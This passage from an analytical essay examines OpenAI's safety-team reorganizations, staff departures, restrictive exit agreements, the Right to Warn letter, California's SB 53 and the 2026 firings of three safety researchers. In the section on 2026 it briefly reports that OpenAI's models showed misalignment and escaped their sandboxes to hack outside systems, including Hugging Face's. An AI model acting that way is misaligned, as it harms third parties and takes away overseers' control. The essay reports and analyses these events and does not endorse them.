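OpenAI was losing other leaders too. Brockman began a sabbatical in August 2024. Murati, whom Kahn's sources named among the executives involved in refusing Superalignment's requests, resigned on September 25. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that two key researchers announced their departures the same day. People had reasons to leave OpenAI that had nothing to do with neglect of safety. But these prominent exits don't establish a company-wide departure rate, and a few executives out of some 1,700 employees is a much smaller proportion than 14 researchers out of 30.

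Beliefs about when AGI would arrive are a subtler factor, because someone who expects it soon, as Kokotajlo did, may quit even if the company has not cut its safety work. But expecting AGI soon does not by itself make someone distrust the company. Schulman said on a podcast in 2024 that AGI could come within two or three years, yet he praised OpenAI's commitment to alignment when he left. The two men disagreed about whether its leaders were responding adequately.

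### The successors to the safety teams

OpenAI's reorganizations would be easier to defend if the teams that inherited the work had lasted. The table follows three of them.

| Team | Leaders | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Preparedness | Madry until July 2024, then Candela and Weng | OpenAI spread its work across several teams in 2025; in 2026 it denied a report that it had disbanded the team |
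| Safety Systems | Weng, then Johannes Heidecke until July 2026, then Saachi Jain as interim head | Continues, under a vice president of research and safety |
| Mission Alignment | Joshua Achiam, from September 2024 | OpenAI disbanded it by February 2026 |

Candela stepped down as head of Preparedness in the spring of 2025 and became an "intern" on a team applying AI to healthcare, saying he wanted to get back to building things. An OpenAI spokesperson said he had been closely involved in revising the Preparedness Framework. The company had also made its Safety Advisory Group, now chaired by Sandhini Agarwal, responsible for governing these risks. His explanation is believable, and the work continued, but OpenAI's team for preventing catastrophes had still lost two heads in nine months.

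Given its size and purpose, Mission Alignment could not have replaced Superalignment's technical research program, although The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* calls it the successor to Superalignment. Platformer reported that OpenAI created Mission Alignment to promote the company's mission and that the team had seven employees when it closed. OpenAI moved the seven to other teams and made Achiam its "chief futurist". He left the company in the summer of 2026.

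When Heidecke left in July 2026, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, the new vice president of research and safety. In a memo that WIRED obtained, Chen argued that safety work should be integrated with the development of new models and have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. He also wrote that coordinating safety work was harder than ever because OpenAI was training models much faster and release cycles had become much shorter.

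Several outside AI safety experts had made a similar argument two years earlier. After OpenAI moved the Superalignment researchers into its main research division in May 2024, they told The Information that separating the two groups might have been a mistake from the start, because it could set them against each other. The argument is reasonable, because researchers who join a project at the beginning can change how a model is trained, while a separate team may see the model only when it is nearly finished.

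Critics answer that a safety team inside the research division has less independence and less power to delay a product. Both sides may be right, because a team can have more influence over a product's design and less power to block its launch. Chen's memo gives the critics some support. If release cycles are getting shorter, there is more pressure on the people running the safety tests, whose manager is now also responsible for research.

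The 2026 departures do not prove that OpenAI was singling out safety. Agarwal left in July, and the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, left soon after. But over about a month OpenAI also lost its chief revenue officer, its former chief operating officer and Altman's deputy, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh*. One of Axios' sources called the changes a long-overdue removal of underperforming leaders.

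"Reorganized, not cut" is a fair description of Safety Systems, which was large in 2024 and still exists. It fits long-term safety research less well, because OpenAI repeatedly closed or dispersed the groups whose main job was to think about more dangerous future systems, even though it reassigned people instead of dismissing them. Job titles do not show whether the reassigned people kept doing the same work, which is the crucial fact.

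### OpenAI's conduct in 2026

OpenAI has since made some expensive decisions in favor of safety. In August 2026 Altman told the journalist Alex Heath that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", meaning they did not reliably do what their developers intended. The company had paused training of its next model, Astra, for two weeks and put a larger training run on hold. The blog thezvi quoted Altman as saying, "I think it is a good time to slow down."

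The larger run was to stay on hold while OpenAI put new safeguards in place. The company said it needed a broader approach than its current Preparedness Framework because of signals from its upcoming models. That summer, Axios reported that OpenAI's most powerful models had escaped their sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, and hacked other parties' systems.

The slowdown is some evidence that OpenAI in 2026 would not always put speed first, but it is weak evidence about 2024. Most of the people who ran the safety teams then have left, and the models are now far more capable. The company paused after its own models had alarmed it, which shows how it responds to a visible danger. The Superalignment researchers wanted compute to work on dangers that nobody could yet observe. OpenAI could have neglected that work in 2024 and changed course when the problems became real.

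## Exit agreements, the Right to Warn letter and what former staff could say

Both readings of the departures rely on what former staff said or didn't say. Until May 2024, OpenAI's contracts gave them strong reasons not to criticize the company. According to Vox, OpenAI employees often received most of their expected pay as equity, in units that are shares in the company's future profits. A quarter of an employee's units normally vested after one year and the rest monthly over the next three. Staff tended to see vested units as money they had already earned.

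### The contracts

The company agreement of Aestas, LLC (2023), a holding company for OpenAI equity, set the rules for employees' units. Section 7.5(c) gave departing employees 60 days to sign a general release, a contract giving up legal claims against the company. If they didn't sign, their units would be "cancelled and reduced to zero". The release had to be in a form acceptable to the company, but the section did not mention disparagement. An employee who read it carefully could reasonably have expected a routine promise not to sue.

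Section 7.9 covered tender offers, the sales OpenAI organized so that staff could turn units into cash. The company set the timing and price of each sale and decided who could take part. Employees could not transfer units without its consent, so they had no other practical way to sell. Section 7.8(g) also let the company buy out a former employee at any time at "Fair Market Value".

OpenAI's (2024) exit papers for people who resigned began with a separation letter that repeated the 60-day condition. The General Release that came with it contained much more than a promise not to sue.

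| Paragraph | What it did | Exceptions and limits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Let the employee keep units that had already vested, and offered nothing else for signing | None |
| 5 | Barred lawsuits over the claims given up | The employee could still give information to government agencies, but waived any money from a resulting case |
| 10 | Kept the terms secret forever | Lawyers, tax advisers, accountants and immediate family; disclosures required by law |
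| 11 | Let OpenAI recover the units, damages and legal fees after a breach | OpenAI first had to establish the breach |
| 14 | Barred disparaging statements "reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation" | Labor rights that an employee cannot waive; compliance with laws and official orders |

Paragraph 14 had no end date and no exception for true statements, so an accurate account of a rushed safety test could have breached it. The exceptions were narrower than they look. An employee could tell an agency about a crime, but in 2024 no US agency regulated most of the dangers that AGI safety staff worried about. The labor rights come from a law that protects employees who act together over pay and working conditions but excludes supervisors. Under paragraph 6, signers also gave up claims for "whistleblowing" as far as the law allowed.

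### One employee's choice

An employee who resigned from OpenAI in early 2024 could have held $2 million in vested units, roughly the value TIME put on Daniel Kokotajlo's equity. On their last day, departing employees lost their unvested units and received exit papers to sign. They should have had 60 days to decide, but Vox found two cases in which the papers expired after seven days. When one employee asked for two more weeks, an OpenAI representative replied that not signing "could impact your equity".

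If she signs, she keeps units worth $2 million on paper, which she can sell only if OpenAI lets her into a tender offer. She cannot criticize the company or tell her friends why she isn't criticizing it. If she does either, OpenAI can take her to private arbitration and try to recover the units.

Under the Aestas agreement, a departing employee who refused to sign would lose her units. Even if she doubted that a court would allow this, OpenAI had another way to pressure her. Vox reported that one former employee turned down the first contract and consulted a lawyer. OpenAI then stopped threatening to cancel his units and told him that unless he signed, he would be shut out of future tender offers, which would have left him with units he couldn't sell.

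The threat can deter her even if she thinks OpenAI is unlikely to carry it out. A 10% chance of losing $2 million is an expected loss of $200,000, and all she gets in return is the freedom to speak.

Lawyers disagreed about how unusual these terms were. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening vested equity was "egregious and unusual". For *OpenAI Fallout*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2024) talked to someone who drafts such contracts for a living. This person thought anyone who accepts equity should expect a non-disparagement clause, but found the seven-day deadline unacceptable.

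Kokotajlo refused to sign the exit agreement. He estimated that the OpenAI units he was risking made up at least 85% of his family's net worth. His refusal is strong evidence that he believed what he said about the company, though it doesn't show that he was right.

### Altman's statement and the reversal

On May 17, 2024, Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that the exit contract banned former employees from criticizing OpenAI for the rest of their lives. They also could not acknowledge that the agreement existed, according to a passage quoted in *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*.

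Altman replied the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He admitted that the exit papers had contained a provision about canceling it, and wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have." Jason Kwon told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had caught it about a month earlier. Mowshowitz pointed out that OpenAI had also said it found the provision in February, and that Piper had seen papers from April 29 with the same language. If the February date is right, the company kept using the language for at least two months after noticing it.

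Piper published the documents on May 22. Kwon and Diane Yoon, the former head of human resources, had signed the separation letter. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the restrictive exit contract. All three signatures on the signature page of the Aestas agreement, dated April 10, 2023, were Altman's.

Altman had therefore signed a contract containing the cancellation rule 13 months before he said he hadn't known about it. This does not prove that he had read section 7.5(c), which was on page 51. Even if he had, he would not have learned from it that OpenAI was using the rule to prevent criticism. But his denial was about canceling equity, which the section covers explicitly, so his signature makes the denial harder to believe. Kwon's position was more awkward because the letter he signed was short and stated the condition plainly.

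The accusation came up again in Musk's lawsuit. Goldman (2025), in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit*, reported that former OpenAI researcher Todor Markov said in a court declaration that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about his knowledge of the exit agreements and his involvement in them. Markov had moved to Anthropic, a competitor, but he told Goldman that a large part of his savings was still in OpenAI equity, so he would lose money if Musk won. The declaration shows that at least one insider rejected Altman's explanation. However, Goldman's article gives only Markov's conclusion and no evidence of what Altman knew. The emails between Altman and the lawyers who drafted the agreement would be more informative.

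OpenAI reversed the policy within a week of the first Vox report. On May 23 it wrote to former employees, saying it had not canceled any vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). It also removed the nondisparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released former staff from it, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual".

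In a mutual clause, each side promises not to criticize the other. The exception for these clauses is reasonable, because otherwise OpenAI would have stayed bound after the former employee was released. But it means outsiders can't tell who is still bound. Mowshowitz suspected that some of the most important former employees had negotiated mutual clauses.

He also doubted that the promise was legally binding without a new contract, and noted that it didn't mention tender offers. When Vox asked about those, OpenAI said that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work". That addressed the concern about people who had joined a competitor, but not about people who had refused to sign.

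### The Right to Warn letter

On June 4, 2024, 13 people published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter to AI companies. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, including Kokotajlo and William Saunders, and the other two were from Google DeepMind. Six of the OpenAI signers were anonymous, including all four current employees. The prominent AI scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

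The signers argued that AI companies know a great deal about the dangers of their systems but have little obligation to tell anyone. They also argued that employees are among the few people who can hold the companies to account until governments can oversee them. But ordinary whistleblower law focuses on illegal activity, and many of the risks that worried the signers were not yet regulated. The law may protect an employee who reports that a company has deceived its investors, but it may not protect one who warns that a company is about to release a dangerous model after too little testing, because the release may not be illegal.

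They asked companies to commit to four principles:

1. Not to ban criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding vested pay.
2. To set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organization.
3. To let staff raise concerns with the public as well, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. Not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

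OpenAI had already conceded much of the first principle. It responded to the letter with its usual statement about its safety record and the value of debate, and pointed to an anonymous hotline for employees' concerns. The hotline only partly met the second principle, because the signers also wanted a way to reach regulators and outside experts.

The fourth principle is the hardest for a company to accept. Confidential information about a dangerous model could help someone misuse it, and an employee who sees only part of a project may misjudge the risk. Even Aschenbrenner, a critic of the company, wanted OpenAI to protect its secrets better. The signers agreed that nobody should release confidential information unnecessarily, and that staff should first try an adequate anonymous process if one existed. But they did not say who would decide whether a process was adequate or had failed, so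 the employee would have to judge, at least at first.

Casey Newton, in Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, objected that the critics offered few details. He found only one specific complaint in that day's press coverage, Kokotajlo's claim about Microsoft's early use of GPT-4. Microsoft later confirmed the claim's central fact. Newton acknowledged that confidentiality agreements might explain the lack of detail. OpenAI's reversal had lifted the ban on criticism but not the duty to keep company information secret. That duty makes it hard for former staff to support their claims and for others to check them.

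The following month, whistleblowers complained about OpenAI's agreements to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). They alleged that the agreements made staff waive their right to whistleblower awards and get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. The General Release fits the first allegation well, since paragraph 5 waives any money from a government case. The waiver matters because the SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects in large cases. The second allegation fits less well. Paragraph 12 required employees to get written consent before disclosing company information, but under paragraph 5 nothing in the release prevented them from informing an agency. Someone who read only paragraph 12 could easily have missed this exception.

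### How much silence and praise prove

The contracts make a former employee's silence weaker evidence that they had no serious complaint about safety. Suppose half of departing employees have such a complaint, and half of those speak out when they are free to, while nobody else does. An employee's silence then lowers the chance that they have a complaint from 50% to 33%. If the contract means that only one in 20 people with complaints speaks out, silence lowers the chance only to 49%. These numbers are invented, but the difference is large for any contract that deters most critics.

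Saunders is the best individual example. Before the reversal, he answered a question about his exit with "no comment". Within weeks of the reversal, he signed the Right to Warn letter under his own name, and in September he testified to the Senate. He had left in February, so he probably learned little new about OpenAI's internal affairs between the refusal and the testimony. The main change was that he was freer to talk about them. The company of other critics and an invitation from the Senate may also have helped.

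Mowshowitz suggested that former employees with no remaining obligation should say so, even if they had no wish to criticize OpenAI. That would make their silence about the company easier to interpret, since people who were still bound were forbidden to admit it. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, an online post, dates the lifetime bans on criticism to 2017 or earlier, so the same uncertainty applies to several years of quiet departures.

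Schulman and Weng left after OpenAI had dropped the clause from its standard papers, so it doesn't explain why their farewell notes were friendly. They may have had other reasons to be polite. Anyone who still held units depended on OpenAI for a chance to sell them, and both worked in a small industry where former colleagues become investors, employers or cofounders. Weng eventually returned to OpenAI. But Schulman denied having a complaint, and these pressures would more naturally lead someone to leave one out. Financial dependence also doesn't silence everyone, since Markov accused Altman of lying while much of his savings was in OpenAI equity.

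### SB 53 and the firings of October 2026

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, partly fills the gap that the Right to Warn signers described. It protects certain employees of companies developing the most advanced models when they report activities that they reasonably believe pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. They don't need to show that the company broke a law. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports.

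The law covers only employees responsible for assessing or managing serious safety incidents. They can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with the power to act. The law does not give them a general right to talk to journalists or outside researchers.

That limit became important when OpenAI fired three safety employees, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, around the start of October 2026. OpenAI's models had escaped their sandboxes and hacked outside systems, including one belonging to Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the nonprofit that OpenAI brought in to investigate, and Balesni also worked on the investigation, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

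OpenAI said that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026)). It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct but gave no details. The company reportedly checked the employees' personal phones and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research (Constantin's *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (2026)). Disappearing messages can hide a leak, but many people use them routinely, so using them does not show that anyone shared a secret.

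The three gave their side a week later in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, wrote that they did not believe they had ever gone beyond the mandates of their jobs in dealing with outsiders. Each gave a different account of what had happened:

- Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
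- Wang said the company objected to her access to an executive's email. She had been given it for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, which it failed to do. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.
- Balesni had worked with other companies on keeping AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. He said he had kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing documents.

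The main disagreement is over whether the rules were clear. OpenAI says they were, but the three wrote that the company was still developing its policies during the Hugging Face investigation and that they had followed the norms of the time. Aschenbrenner defended himself in much the same way in 2024. A company can have legitimate reasons to punish careless handling of secrets. But if it fires people for breaking unclear rules, cautious employees will stop talking to outside experts even when their work requires it.

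The firings also show how the pressure on staff has changed. In 2024, it came mainly from the threat to their equity when they left. Korbak and his colleagues criticized OpenAI publicly within days of leaving, but they feared that remaining staff would now be afraid to speak. SB 53 may not help in a case like Korbak's, because METR is neither a government authority nor part of OpenAI.

Nolan (2026) argued in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that the episode showed that AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. On October 29, twenty House Democrats asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. Their letter, which Constantin described, also cited a New York Times report that two employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face breach, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models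 during tests. The executives reportedly answered that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. The lawmakers gave OpenAI until November 13 to explain what Korbak, Wang and Balesni had shared, with whom, and why that justified firing them.
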